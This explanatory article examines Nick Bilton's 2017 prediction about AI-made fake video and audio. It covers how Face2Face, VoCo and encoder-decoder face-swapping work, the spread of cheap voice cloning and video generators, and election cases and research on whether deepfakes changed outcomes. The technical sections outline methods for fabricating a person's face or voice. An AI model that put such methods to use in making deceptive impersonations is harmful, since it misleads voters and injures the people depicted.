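# Nick Bilton's 2017 warning about AI-made fake video and audio

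## What did Nick Bilton warn of in 2017?

In late January 2017 the technology journalist Nick Bilton published an essay, "Fake News Is About to Get Even Scarier than You Ever Dreamed", on the Hive, a Vanity Fair site. He had come across two pieces of experimental software. One changed a person's facial expressions in existing video, and the other produced new speech in a real person's voice. He thought ordinary people would soon have such tools, and that false news would become far worse as a result. The common word for what he described, "deepfake", dates from the end of that year. It means video, audio or an image in which AI makes a person seem to say or do something they did not.

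Bilton made four predictions, and some could prove right while others prove wrong. Anyone would be able to make such fakes (access). People would be unable to tell them from real recordings (realism). The fakes would have their effect before any correction could counter them (spread). And people exposed by real recordings would call them fake (denial). Bilton made the access and realism claims in the essay. The spread and denial claims come from his interview later that year with the radio producer Simon Adler (2017), for an episode still available as Radiolab's *Breaking News* (2019). Radiolab is a documentary programme from New York Public Radio.

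Forecasting was a large part of Bilton's work. He was at The New York Times from 2003 to 2016, first as a design editor and a researcher in its research and development labs, later as a technology columnist and lead writer of its Bits blog. He then moved to Vanity Fair as a special correspondent. When Adler asked about his record, Bilton said he had foreseen phones that worked like supercomputers and social media displacing newspapers as the driver of news, and he called the record "pretty good". In May 2026 CBS News made him executive producer of its weekly news magazine, 60 Minutes, so he now shares responsibility for judging whether footage is real.

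### Fake news after the 2016 election

By "fake news" Bilton meant invented stories presented as journalism, which is how most people used the phrase in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. Eveleth (2016) gave typical examples in *Extra! Extra!*, a 6 December episode of the podcast Flash Forward. BuzzFeed had compiled the fake stories that outperformed real news on Facebook, and three of the top five were about Hillary Clinton's emails. In one, WikiLeaks had confirmed that she sold weapons to ISIS; in another, an FBI agent suspected of leaking her emails had died in an apparent murder-suicide. Two days before the episode came out, Edgar Maddison Welch fired several shots in a Washington pizzeria, hitting nobody, after reading that Clinton ran a child sex ring from its back room.

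Fake news was only one of the new features of that campaign. Persily (2017) argued in the Journal of Democracy that fake news, automated social-media accounts, domestic and foreign propaganda, and the winning campaign's own use of new media had together upset the established ways of running for president.

The meaning of "fake news" was also beginning to shift. Amy Webb, a professional forecaster who heads the Future Today Institute, told Eveleth that a story is "only perceived as fake to people who disagree with it", and asked who was to decide. Trump soon began using the phrase against news organisations whose coverage he disliked. Hirst (2017) recorded in *Towards a political economy of fake news* that by the end of 2017 the Collins Dictionary had made "fake news" its word of the year and credited Trump with popularising it. Both senses matter for Bilton, because his essay is about invented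 stories, while on Radiolab he imagined Trump using the phrase to dismiss a recording.

The stories Eveleth described were written, so a reader who doubted them could at least ask for a recording. Bilton warned about what would happen once forgers could fake the recording too.

### The essay

Bilton told Radiolab that the idea began in his living room, when a friend asked whether he had seen what Adobe had just put out. This was VoCo, an audio editor that Adobe had shown at its Adobe Max conference in November 2016. In the essay, he explained that a user gives the program ten to 20 minutes of someone's speech and then types words, which come out in that person's voice. He wrote that the voice "doesn't sound even remotely computer-generated or made up. It sounds real." Boing Boing quoted this passage in a post of 31 January, *The future of fake news is real-time video manipulation* (2017),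 so the essay appeared no later than that date.

Bilton's claim about realism is a strong one to base on a stage demonstration that impressed him. The Adobe researcher had altered a few words in one sentence spoken by the comedian Keegan-Michael Key, and Adobe had picked both the sentence and the changes. The essay offers no test of whether listeners could pick out the altered words. Bilton also called VoCo a product, but it was not one yet. Durin Gleaves, Adobe's product manager for audio, told Adler some months later that the company had shared it with nobody and that he did not have a copy himself.

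His second example was Face2Face, a facial reenactment program that transfers one person's expressions onto another person's face in existing video. Bilton credited it to Stanford. FuJo's *Facial Manipulation Technology*, another early article on the same two programs, noted that the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics also helped develop it. In the demonstration video, a man with a goatee pulls faces at a webcam, and George W. Bush pulls the same faces in an old CNN clip. Bilton said on Radiolab that the videos had left him with his "mouth agape".

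The access claim rests mainly on this second program, Face2Face. Bilton was perhaps most frightened that the technology would leave the universities "one day soon", and that "you or I" would then make fake clips "as easily as regular people created fake-news stories during this cycle". He expected this because Face2Face needed only a news clip from YouTube and a laptop webcam, not the banks of computers that an animation studio such as Pixar uses. OODA Loop's *Fake News Is About to Get Even Scarier than You Ever Dreamed*, a brief for security professionals, reproduced the passage.

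Bilton was predicting that forging video would become as easy as writing a fake story was in 2016, which took no skill beyond typing and almost no money. That is a more demanding standard than "soon" and "easily" might suggest. His evidence, though, concerned hardware, and cheap hardware does not give anyone the software, which in Adobe's case was still in the laboratory. He gave no year for "one day soon" and named no coming election, so nobody can fault the prediction for missing a deadline, but it is also harder to credit as a forecast.

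### What he added on Radiolab

Bilton described the harm to Adler in more detail. When he watched the Adobe video, he thought of Trump's voice, or Vladimir Putin's. He imagined an audio clip spreading online in which Putin and Paul Manafort, who chaired Trump's campaign for part of 2016, discussed how to get Trump into the White House. For video, he first thought someone could combine cloned voices with computer-generated actors like those in Star Wars to stage a conversation between Clinton and Trump. Then he found Face2Face, which removed the need to build an actor. He said that anyone who combined it with voice cloning would be "the ultimate puppeteer", able to make anyone talk about anything with any emotion. The forger would only have to post the result on Twitter or Facebook, he said, and if it was shocking enough it would be everywhere within minutes.

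Bilton based his claim about spread on what he had seen during the election. A false story, he said, would reach "millions and millions of people in mere seconds", and rebutting it afterwards made no difference because by then "it had done its job". He expected fake audio and video to work the same way in the next few years, except that "no one's gonna know what's real and what's not".

This reasoning doesn't show that a fake video would change the minds of the people it reached. About seven weeks before the essay came out, Enrique Armijo, a law professor at Elon University, told Eveleth that persuasion had already become impossible. Audiences agreed with a speaker before the speaker began, he said, and real-time fact-checking made no difference to them. If Armijo was right, a forged video would mostly reach people who already believed its message. Adler cited the pizzeria case to argue that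 someone who believes so absurd a story from a written article is unlikely to stop and examine a video. But the case also shows that a determined believer needs little evidence, so a video might add little.

Bilton illustrated the denial claim with the Access Hollywood tape, the recording published a month before the election in which Trump boasts of grabbing women. He had noticed that Trump is heard throughout the tape but isn't seen until he steps off a bus at the end. Had voice cloning (new speech in a particular person's voice, made from recordings of that person) been available, Bilton said, he could "guarantee" that Trump would have called the tape fake audio, and it would have been "this video's word against his". Later writers used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage of being able to dismiss a real recording as fake. Jad Abumrad, one of Radiolab's two hosts, thought this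 was the real problem, and compared it with the tobacco industry's campaign in the 1960s and 1970s to raise just enough doubt about cancer research that nothing happened.

The most direct reply in the programme came from Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked on animating faces. She guessed that once people know fake video exists, they will be more sceptical of everything they read and see. This partly answers the claim about realism, since a wary viewer is harder to fool, but it does nothing to stop people who deny that real recordings are genuine. Bilton's imagined Trump would want a public that doubts all recordings, and making people warier of fakes risks making them less likely to believe real footage.

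Bilton was somewhat unclear about whether such fakes were already possible. He introduced the Access Hollywood example with "if that technology existed today", but when Adler asked whether someone could make such a clip then, he said it was "entirely possible".

### Others who gave the same warning

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, had reached much the same view five weeks before Bilton. On 22 December 2016, he responded to an article on the technology site The Verge with a post of a few lines, *The Future of Faking Audio and Video* (Schneier, 2016). He wrote that audio and video were becoming "easy to fake, and easier to fake undetectably", that this would make propaganda easier, and that he had no good solution.

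Readers who replied to Schneier supplied most of what Bilton would later say. One named VoCo within half an hour. Another described Face2Face and linked to an April 2016 item on the financial blog Zero Hedge, whose web address contained a warning not to trust anything seen on television. A third made almost exactly Bilton's claim about spread, arguing that it didn't matter whether fakes could be detected, because by the time one is out "it's too late" and the public has no patience for corrections.

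Readers also discussed denial, in the context of courts. One described motorists who contest a speeding photograph by demanding proof that nobody tampered with the file. Another doubted that this often succeeds, arguing that faking a photograph is possible but not trivial and hardly anyone has a motive to do it, so a court will sensibly assume the picture is real. That argument is good as long as faking takes effort. If Bilton was right about access, it gets weaker every year, so the denial claim partly depends on the access claim.

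Some other early warnings had a different focus. Webb, talking to Eveleth, compared fake news with the yellow journalism of the 1890s, when two New York newspapers competed for readers with scare headlines and faked interviews. The speed and scale had changed, and she expected machine-learning tools to, in effect, create misleading content and distribute it without much human help. Eddy Borges Rey, a lecturer at the University of Stirling, told the BBC in remarks reported by The Sociable that Adobe's programmers had been "swept along with the excitement" and had ignored the ethical dilemmas. He was thinking of lawyers and journalists, who rely on recordings as evidence.

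More such articles followed during 2017. MIT Technology Review's *Real or Fake?* covered both Face2Face and Lyrebird, a Montreal company that had published clips of Barack Obama, Trump and Clinton appearing to endorse its voice software. The Economist's *Fake news* (2017), from 1 July, opened with a video by the German artist Mario Klingemann in which the singer Françoise Hardy, then 73, looks about 20 and speaks with the voice of Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway. The Guardian's *The future of fake news* (2017) told readers not to believe everything they read, see or hear. Because so many people drew the same conclusion from the same few demonstrations, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bilton's comparison with the fake stories of 2016 was a greater contribution than the alarm itself, and it gives later readers something to measure his forecast against.

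### Reception

Responses to the essay came quickly and were light in tone at first. Boing Boing, a blog about technology and culture, described the tools as a kind of real-time Photoshop for moving images and audio and told readers to get ready for a world "even more post-truthy". In the comments, one reader jokingly called the report "overblown and alarmist", citing a Skype call in which former president Bush had assured him that the technology was decades away. The joke depends on the claim that the fakes are realistic. Another reader argued seriously that the false images were a smaller threat than their mere possibility, which "allows anyone to dismiss anything as having been doctored". That reader also expected trusted gatekeepers to start signing authentic video and charging for it.

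The essay's largest effect was the Radiolab episode. Adler told Bilton that the article had sent shivers down his spine, and the programme's other host, Robert Krulwich, thanked Bilton in the closing credits "for inspiring this whole story". Adler's team raised the concern with people who would have to deal with such fakes, and made a fake of Obama themselves. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College computer scientist who examines suspect images for news agencies, noticed flaws in the demonstration videos but thought them "neither here nor there" given how fast the technology was moving. When asked whether Adler should be terrified, he said yes. Jon Klein, a former president of CNN's American network, was equally alarmed and doubted that journalists could tell real from fake without engineers beside them. Klein had earlier been the CBS executive in charge of 60 Minutes, which Bilton now runs.

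Radiolab re-released the episode on 19 November 2019. According to Adler's programme note for *Breaking News*, it did so because a new story was due the following week about what happens when such tools "get released into the wild".

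## How did the tools work, and who can use their successors?

Bilton knew Face2Face and VoCo from their demonstration videos. The researchers' papers show that each program did one narrow job and worked best on suitable material. Neither used the neural networks that almost all later fakes depend on.

### Face2Face

Face2Face treats a face as a set of numbers. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2020), in *Face2Face*, a paper they first presented in 2016, start from a 3D model of a head with about 53,000 points. Eighty numbers set the shape of a particular person's face, another 80 set the colouring of the skin, and 76 set the expression. In outline:

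face shape = average face + identity adjustment (80 numbers) + expression adjustment (76 numbers)

Because identity and expression are separate, the program can change a person's expression and leave the rest of the face alone.

First it has to find the right numbers for the person in the target video. It guesses, draws the resulting face, compares the drawing with the real frame, and changes the guess to bring down an error score:

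error = 1 × colour difference + 10 × landmark distance + 0.000025 × implausibility

The colour term compares the drawing and the frame pixel by pixel. The landmark term measures how far points such as the corners of the mouth are from where a separate tracker locates them. The last term grows as the face departs from the average, which keeps the program from choosing a distorted face that happens to match the pixels. A shadow in a single frame can look like a hollow cheek, so the program fits six frames of the same person together, with varying lighting and expressions. This takes about 20 seconds.

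After that, the program works live, tracking the expressions of both the actor at the webcam and the target in the clip. Because people smile differently, it doesn't copy the actor's 76 expression numbers to the target. It measures how each small triangle of the actor's face has moved from its resting position, then solves for the numbers that would move the target's triangles in the same way.

Face2Face handles the inside of the mouth separately. Earlier systems pasted in the actor's own mouth or used a set of artificial teeth, and both looked wrong. Face2Face searches the target's footage for a frame in which the mouth is close to the required shape, favouring frames that resemble the last one it used so that the teeth don't jump about. It warps that mouth to fit, draws the altered face under the estimated lighting, and blends the result into the original frame.

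Bilton was right about the hardware. Thies and colleagues ran all this at about 28 frames a second with a Logitech webcam and a desktop computer that had an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, which sold for about $1,000.

Face2Face had limits that were easy to overlook in the demonstration video. It worked poorly when long hair or a beard covered part of the face, or when the lighting made hard shadows or shiny highlights. If the target barely moved, the program had too few mouth images to choose from. The head still moved as it had in the original clip. Above all, the program produced no sound, so anyone who wanted to make Bush appear to say something new had to get his voice from somewhere else.

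Thies and colleagues aimed for changes that would be "virtually impossible to notice". They compared their results with those of other software, and they reanimated one actor with that actor's own expressions so that they could check the result against the real footage. The average error was about 0.4 of a pixel. That is impressive, but they didn't test the videos on viewers, so it doesn't show whether someone watching the news would notice anything odd.

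### VoCo

VoCo, Adobe's voice editor, makes new words by joining fragments of recorded speech. The research paper *VoCo* (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2017) opens with an example in which "sixteen" is changed to "seventeen" in a recorded sentence. The speaker had never said "seventeen", so the program assembled it from pieces of "else", "seventy", "want" and "seen".

To choose the pieces, the program first lines up the recording with its transcript, marking where each speech sound begins and ends. It picks the ready-made synthetic voice that sounds most like the speaker and uses it to read the same transcript, producing matching pairs of sounds. When the user types a new word, the program generates it in the synthetic voice and searches the speaker's recording for fragments that resemble it in sound and length and that join smoothly. It fades the assembled word into the sentence.

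To test their program on listeners, Jin and colleagues gave it 40 minutes of speech from each of four people and used it to replace one word in each of 44 other sentences. They told listeners that a computer might or might not have edited a word. Listeners judged the automatic edits to be original recordings 57% of the time for the women's voices and 68% for the men's. When the researchers chose among alternative versions and adjusted difficult words by hand, the figures rose to 71% and 76%. So Bilton's "It sounds real" was usually a fair description when only one word was replaced.

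Bilton was less justified in imagining Putin and Manafort in conversation. Jin and colleagues wrote that VoCo could produce only a word or short phrase, because the synthetic voice that guided it had unnatural rhythm and intonation over anything longer. The longest new phrase in the stage demonstration was "three times". Some press coverage suggested that VoCo could do more, including fxguide's *What sorcery is this?*, an article for visual-effects artists that credited the program with producing whole new sentences.

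VoCo's strongest support for Bilton's claim about access came from another experiment, which compared it with two professional audio engineers. Working by hand with 80 seconds of speech, the engineers needed between 15 and 36 minutes to build each of four words. VoCo took about a minute to process the same recording and less than a second per word, and listeners rated its words higher. With VoCo, a user could do this specialist work by typing.

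VoCo needed more speech than the essay's ten to 20 minutes. After the demonstration, the filmmaking site No Film School (2016) reported that it needed about 20 minutes, and Durin Gleaves of Adobe told Radiolab that 20 would do but 40 was better. The paper also gives 20 to 40. That was still far less than for a conventional custom voice, which, according to Jin and colleagues, might start from ten hours of recordings and many hours of human labelling. The difference hardly matters for a president, whose speeches are all online, but it determines whether a forger can imitate a private person at all.

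### How much of this was AI?

The tools relied less on deep learning than the word "deepfake" now implies. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Zeyu Jin, who gave the stage demonstration, told fxguide that the version shown was "not based on deep learning" and relied mostly on mathematical optimisation and the analysis of speech sounds. He expected neural networks to take over, and said his team already had some good results with them. Face2Face also used optimisation, to fit a statistical model of faces. Both programs count as AI in a loose sense, since they draw on example data, but neither improved by training on more and more data.

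Researchers at the University of Washington were already using the newer approach. In *Synthesizing Obama*, Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) trained a neural network on 17 hours of Obama's weekly video addresses to predict the shape of his mouth from the sound of his voice. Their software then generated a realistic mouth and lower face to match and merged them into an existing video of him, without needing an actor. People often open their mouths before they speak, so the researchers improved the result with a simple delay of a fifth of a second, which let the network use upcoming sound to predict each mouth shape.

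*Lip syncing Obama*, the University of Washington's July 2017 announcement, described clips of Obama speaking about terrorism and fatherhood over footage from addresses on other subjects. The words were all his own, and the program couldn't invent speech. But when Suwajanakorn and colleagues tried a voice impressionist, the lips still matched reasonably well, so a forger with a good mimic would not have needed voice cloning.

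Ordinary people could not have repeated the work. Preparing the footage took about two weeks on ten networked computers, and training took a few more hours. The quality improved as the researchers increased the training video from three minutes to one hour, then seven, then 14, and they admitted that finding hours of footage of a non-celebrity would be hard. They compared their clips with Face2Face's and judged the mouths in their own more realistic, partly because they had built their system for one man, while Face2Face could start on a new person in seconds.

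### Radiolab tries to make one

Adler's 2017 attempt is a useful check on these claims because he had no training in the technology. Adobe would not provide VoCo, so he went to Matthew Aylett, chief science officer of CereProc, an Edinburgh speech company that had already built a synthetic George W. Bush voice for fun. Aylett had used about six hours of Bush's weekly addresses, at least nine times as much speech as VoCo needed. CereProc's software cut the recordings into tiny sounds and joined them into new sentences.

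Adler planned a scene in which Bush tells Obama a joke, and a writer for the comedy series Veep supplied the script. The hosts, Abumrad and Krulwich, called the resulting voices "terrible", and Krulwich couldn't make out the word "cortisol". Aylett had warned that conversation was especially hard to synthesise but expected a moving face to hide some of the faults. The video failed too, so this went untested. Two graduate students at the University of Southern California tried to reanimate an old clip of the two presidents together, but it showed Obama from the side too often and the lighting was wrong.

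The team then tried something simpler. It combined video of Obama's last weekly address, in which he faces the camera, with audio of a real talk he gave in Chicago after leaving office. This time it replaced only a word or two here and there, to make him seem to be giving up on politics. Adler filmed himself reading the script so that his facial movements could control Obama's. Abumrad had expected to laugh at the result but was "genuinely spooked". Adler had wanted to release it without telling anyone, but changed his mind when he saw it.

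Abumrad overstated how easy the fake was to make when he concluded that "a bunch of idiots" could do this quickly and for no money. The programme paid nothing because a speech company and a university laboratory did the difficult parts as a favour, which most people could not have arranged. The successful clip also avoided everything the tools did badly by showing one speaker, facing forward, saying mostly what he had really said. The demonstrations had used the same kind of material without drawing attention to it. But a forger can choose the material too, and changing a single word in a real speech may be enough for a lie. In early 2017 someone with expert help could make a convincing fake, and Bilton was predicting that such help would soon be unnecessary.

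### Face swapping reaches the public

Within the year, people no longer needed Stanford to release tools like Face2Face in order to make one kind of fake video. Late in 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" used a neural network to put one person's face onto another's body, a route Bilton had not foreseen.

The method uses two kinds of network. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. As *MesoNet* (2018) explains, the trick is to train one encoder on pictures of both people but give each person a separate decoder. The two training tasks are:

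- picture of A → shared encoder → decoder A → picture of A
- picture of B → shared encoder → decoder B → picture of B

Because the same encoder processes both faces, it comes to record what they have in common, such as which way the head is turned and whether the mouth is open. Each decoder adds one person's features. To swap the faces, the user runs a picture of A through the encoder and then through decoder B. This produces B's face with A's expression and lighting, which the software merges back into the frame. Repeating this for every frame produces a video.

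The forger needed a good collection of pictures of both people and a lot of time. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the original method required new training for each pair of faces. According to *OGAN* (2020), that training took several days on high-end graphics cards. The software was free. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) found several open-source programs based on the original network, of which DeepFaceLab was among the most popular. *DeepFaceLab* (2020), by Petrov, Gao and colleagues, describes the program as easy to use and capable of cinema quality. Seven of the paper's 11 writers gave their occupation as freelancer.

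This gave people access to face-swapping, but it was still much harder than typing a fake story, which was Bilton's standard for ease. The swap also left the audio unchanged, so the victim's face appeared with someone else's voice. Later face-swapping methods handle identity separately from pose and lighting, and some can work from a single photograph without new training.

### Voices from seconds of speech

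Voice cloning became easy when developers stopped building a new voice for every speaker and instead trained one network on recordings of many people. The network learns how voices differ, so it can imitate a new speaker from a short sample. Researchers call this "zero-shot" because the network has had no training on that person. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech for Text-Based Insertion in Audio Narration* (2021) applied the idea to VoCo's task of adding a word the speaker never recorded. By then, several editing tools let users change narration by editing the transcript.

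The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice fell quickly. In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, but did not release it. The same month ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened a cloning service to the public for a few dollars a month. A customer uploaded a short recording, ticked a box to confirm having the right to use it, and typed the words to be spoken. Aylett's imitation of Bush had used six hours of speech. Needing that much had helped protect people who aren't famous, but now a voicemail greeting can be long enough.

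Adobe was more cautious. Adobe Research's *The Story of Project Dub Dub Dub* (2025) describes a translation tool, first shown in 2023 and now part of the company's Firefly products, that keeps the speaker's voice, tone and cadence. A related service adjusts the speaker's lips. Advertisers had described almost the same use to Adler, giving the example of Jennifer Aniston selling make-up in Mandarin. The translation tool regenerates whole speeches, which VoCo never could, but it is meant to translate what the speaker said rather than let a user type something new.

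### Video from a typed sentence

Text-to-video generators also work without an original clip. The user types a description, and a network trained on huge amounts of video starts from random noise and refines it step by step into moving pictures that fit the words. Google added sound to its Veo generator in May 2025, and on 30 September OpenAI released Sora 2 with synchronised dialogue and sound effects (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). In its *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI promised more realistic video that followed the user's instructions more closely. The accompanying phone app was free at first, within limits. Making a short talking video now took a sentence of text and a few minutes' wait, which meets Bilton's standard almost exactly.

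OpenAI shut down Sora in March 2026 because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April. Gray (2026), in *Sora UK 2026*, added that British users never had access to it. The shutdown shows that generated video, unlike a written fake, is still expensive to make, and that users found it cheap because OpenAI was paying much of the bill.

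The closure made little difference to what the public can do. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that xAI and Google had continued with their own generators and that OpenAI was considering a return. Antipov's *Нейросети для генерации видео*, an October 2026 Russian guide to video generators, covers Veo, ByteDance's Seedance, Kling, Runway and several others, including some that people can run on their own computers. OpenArt's sales page, *AI Art Generator*, advertises more than 100 models in one place and invites visitors to start free "in seconds".

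Users still can't fully control what video generators produce. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) reports that when leading generators were asked for particular dances that winter, none of the videos showed the requested dance. The models have improved since, and this weakness would matter little to a political forger, who usually wants a person talking to a camera.

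### Limits on imitating real people

In 2016 Jin could offer few safeguards against misuse. He told ITBusiness.ca, in *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone’s mouth*, that he hoped people would show "personal constraint", and that otherwise his team would have to find ways to protect the feature and detect its use. Makers of video generators have since added stricter rules. Sora asked people to record themselves in the app before they could appear in videos, and let them decide who else could use their likeness. It refused requests to depict public figures who had not agreed.

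ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, added safeguards to Seedance after pressure from Hollywood, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026 (Knapp, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, 2026). The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding in August (Chen, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*, 2026). The safeguards seem to have some effect. PlayGround.ru, a Russian games site, described a study in which the newest version of Seedance blocked deepfakes of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt (*Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*).

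These arrangements protect some people much better than others. Cruise and Pitt have studios with lawyers behind them, and the agreement with ByteDance is about intellectual property. A local councillor or a schoolteacher has no trade association to send a letter, and a filter that recognises film stars may not recognise either of them. A company also can't enforce its rules on a model that somebody has downloaded. Rules about real people don't prevent someone from making a video of an invented eyewitness, which may be just as useful for deceiving people.

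### Was Bilton right about access?

Bilton was mostly right that "you or I" would "one day soon" be able to make fake video and audio on a computer. Silent face swaps that took days of computing arrived in less than a year, cheap voice cloning in about six years, and video with speech from a typed sentence in nearly nine. Some of this came later than readers would have expected if they took "soon" to mean the next election, but few forecasts from January 2017 about what ordinary people could do with a computer have held up so well.

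Bilton's reasoning was weaker than his conclusion. The early face-swap programs spread because strangers gave the code away, not because hardware was cheap, and they needed more powerful equipment than he had in mind. Today's easiest tools run on computers that almost none of their users could afford, and companies rent out access to them. Those companies can refuse a request or close a service, which nobody could do to a person typing fake news in 2016. Making a convincing fake of a particular famous person therefore still takes some effort, but that now means finding a tool with looser restrictions rather than knowing someone in a university laboratory.

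## Have fake video and audio made false news worse?

Bilton claimed that a fake quickly reaches millions of people and influences them before anyone corrects it. This combines the separate questions of how many fakes exist, how many people see them, and whether seeing them changes anyone's beliefs or vote. The number of fakes has certainly grown, because making one now costs so little. Researchers disagree about whether their audience and effect have grown too.

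Later research on the period Bilton was drawing on supports what he said about how fast false stories spread, but not what he said about the size of their audience. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in a 2018 paper in Science, followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that true ones took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. But Grinberg and colleagues, in Science in 2019, matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 1% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 campaign, so much of the apparent audience was a small group of people who saw many false stories.

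### The Pelosi video and the 2020 election

One of the best-known manipulated political videos of the years after Bilton's essay was made without AI. In May 2019 somebody slowed a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to about three-quarters of its normal speed, so that she seemed drunk. One copy on Facebook had more than two million views within days. Researchers use the word "cheapfake" for misleading media made by ordinary editing, such as slowing, cutting or mislabelling a real clip.

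Many people forecast that deepfakes would disrupt the 2020 presidential election, but that did not happen. That September, Tim Hwang and Clint Watts, who both study online disinformation, wrote that cheapfakes still dominated. The Pelosi video spread as widely as Bilton had feared fakes would, but its maker had only slowed the footage down, which any editing program can do.

### Two fakes on the eve of a vote

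The nearest thing to Bilton's imagined recording of Putin and Manafort appeared in Slovakia on 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election. Thousands of people shared the audio, in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seem to discuss buying votes. Both immediately said it was fake, but Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last two days before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut.

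Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, and some writers abroad attributed the result to the recording. That inference is weak, because Smer had led most polls that year and nobody has shown how many voters heard the clip, believed it and changed their minds.

The second case is better documented. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters got phone calls in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told them to save their vote for November. The call went to as many as 20,000 people, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The state's attorney general called it a fake the day before the vote, and Biden won comfortably even though his name wasn't on the ballot. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

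Far more people must have learned of the call from news reports exposing it as fake than ever received it. Something similar happened in August 2024, when Trump shared images suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. Swift corrected the claim on social media, where she has far more followers than most fact-checkers.

### The 78 deepfakes of 2024

Single cases attract attention because they are unusual, so a count is more useful. In December 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published one in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every entry in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world, and judged whether the person responsible had meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 of the 78 cases. In 19 of those, candidates or their supporters were improving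 their own campaign material, for instance by translating a speech. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis talked to voters using an AI clone of it, and told them he was doing so.

For each of the other 39, four of which were financial scams, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI, for example with a photo editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired stage actor and no AI.

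The News Literacy Project found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 American election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In one Indian example, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for Narendra Modi.

Tech Policy Press reported that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, likewise found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results of the British, French, European or American elections. PolitiFact talked to experts who had expected worse and reached the same conclusion about the American campaign in *Not the AI election*.

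Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their count, which comes from a database of known cases, leaves out whatever nobody noticed. A separate German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period has 133 entries, so the true number may be higher but not enormous. Their cost comparison is less convincing. A few hundred dollars is little to a national campaign, but it is an obstacle to someone who wants several hundred versions of the same lie. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook engineer who leaked its internal research, explained why the number of versions matters in remarks reported by Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). She said someone can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past the platform's moderators.

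### Is false news limited by demand?

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the fullest case against Bilton's reasoning in a 2023 article, *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that people have limited attention and that the internet already held far more false news than anyone was reading. Most people get their news from mainstream sources and see little false news. The minority who consume a lot of it do so because they are strongly partisan or distrust institutions, and a bigger supply doesn't create more such people. Better quality doesn't make much difference either, since bad quality never put this audience off and propagandists could already make good fakes when they wanted to. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* applies the same reasoning to voting and concludes that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results.

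Kapoor and Narayanan add that false news succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message, as the law professor Enrique Armijo had told Eveleth in 2016. That would explain why a crudely slowed video does as well as a sophisticated forgery. A 2021 experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues is consistent with this. They showed more than 7,000 Americans political messages either as video or as a transcript. People were somewhat more likely to believe the events had happened when they saw the video, but video was hardly any better than text at changing their attitudes. Bilton had assumed that video would make false news far more powerful than written stories had.

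Kapoor and Narayanan say that this argument may apply best to polarised, close races in which both sides already reach all the voters they can. A council election in a town with no newspaper is different, because voters may have no firm views that a fake would contradict, and no reporter to expose it. Brady Smith, a Republican, said in remarks reported by The Express Tribune (2026) that by May 2026 AI was cheap enough for local groups and candidates for minor offices to be using it.

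Simon and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan, explain the shortage of harmful deepfakes by quality, cost and distribution. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes it instead to the choices of the influencers and political consultants who make AI content. According to the paper, they often make the AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because a hidden attack on an opponent carries legal and reputational risks. Whether this content reaches an audience then depends largely on the social context. If the paper is right, campaigns held back in 2024 partly because they didn't think they could get away with harmful deepfakes, and that restraint could disappear quickly.

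### The midterms of 2026

Campaigns' wariness of AI disappeared quickly. A study in November 2025 still found them wary, but that was already changing when PolitiFact cited the study the following spring. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026, with about $20 million spent on showing them. By 4 September, there were 164 ads and spending had reached almost $80 million, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October there were 220 ads and spending was more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck (2026) reported the total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and said that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

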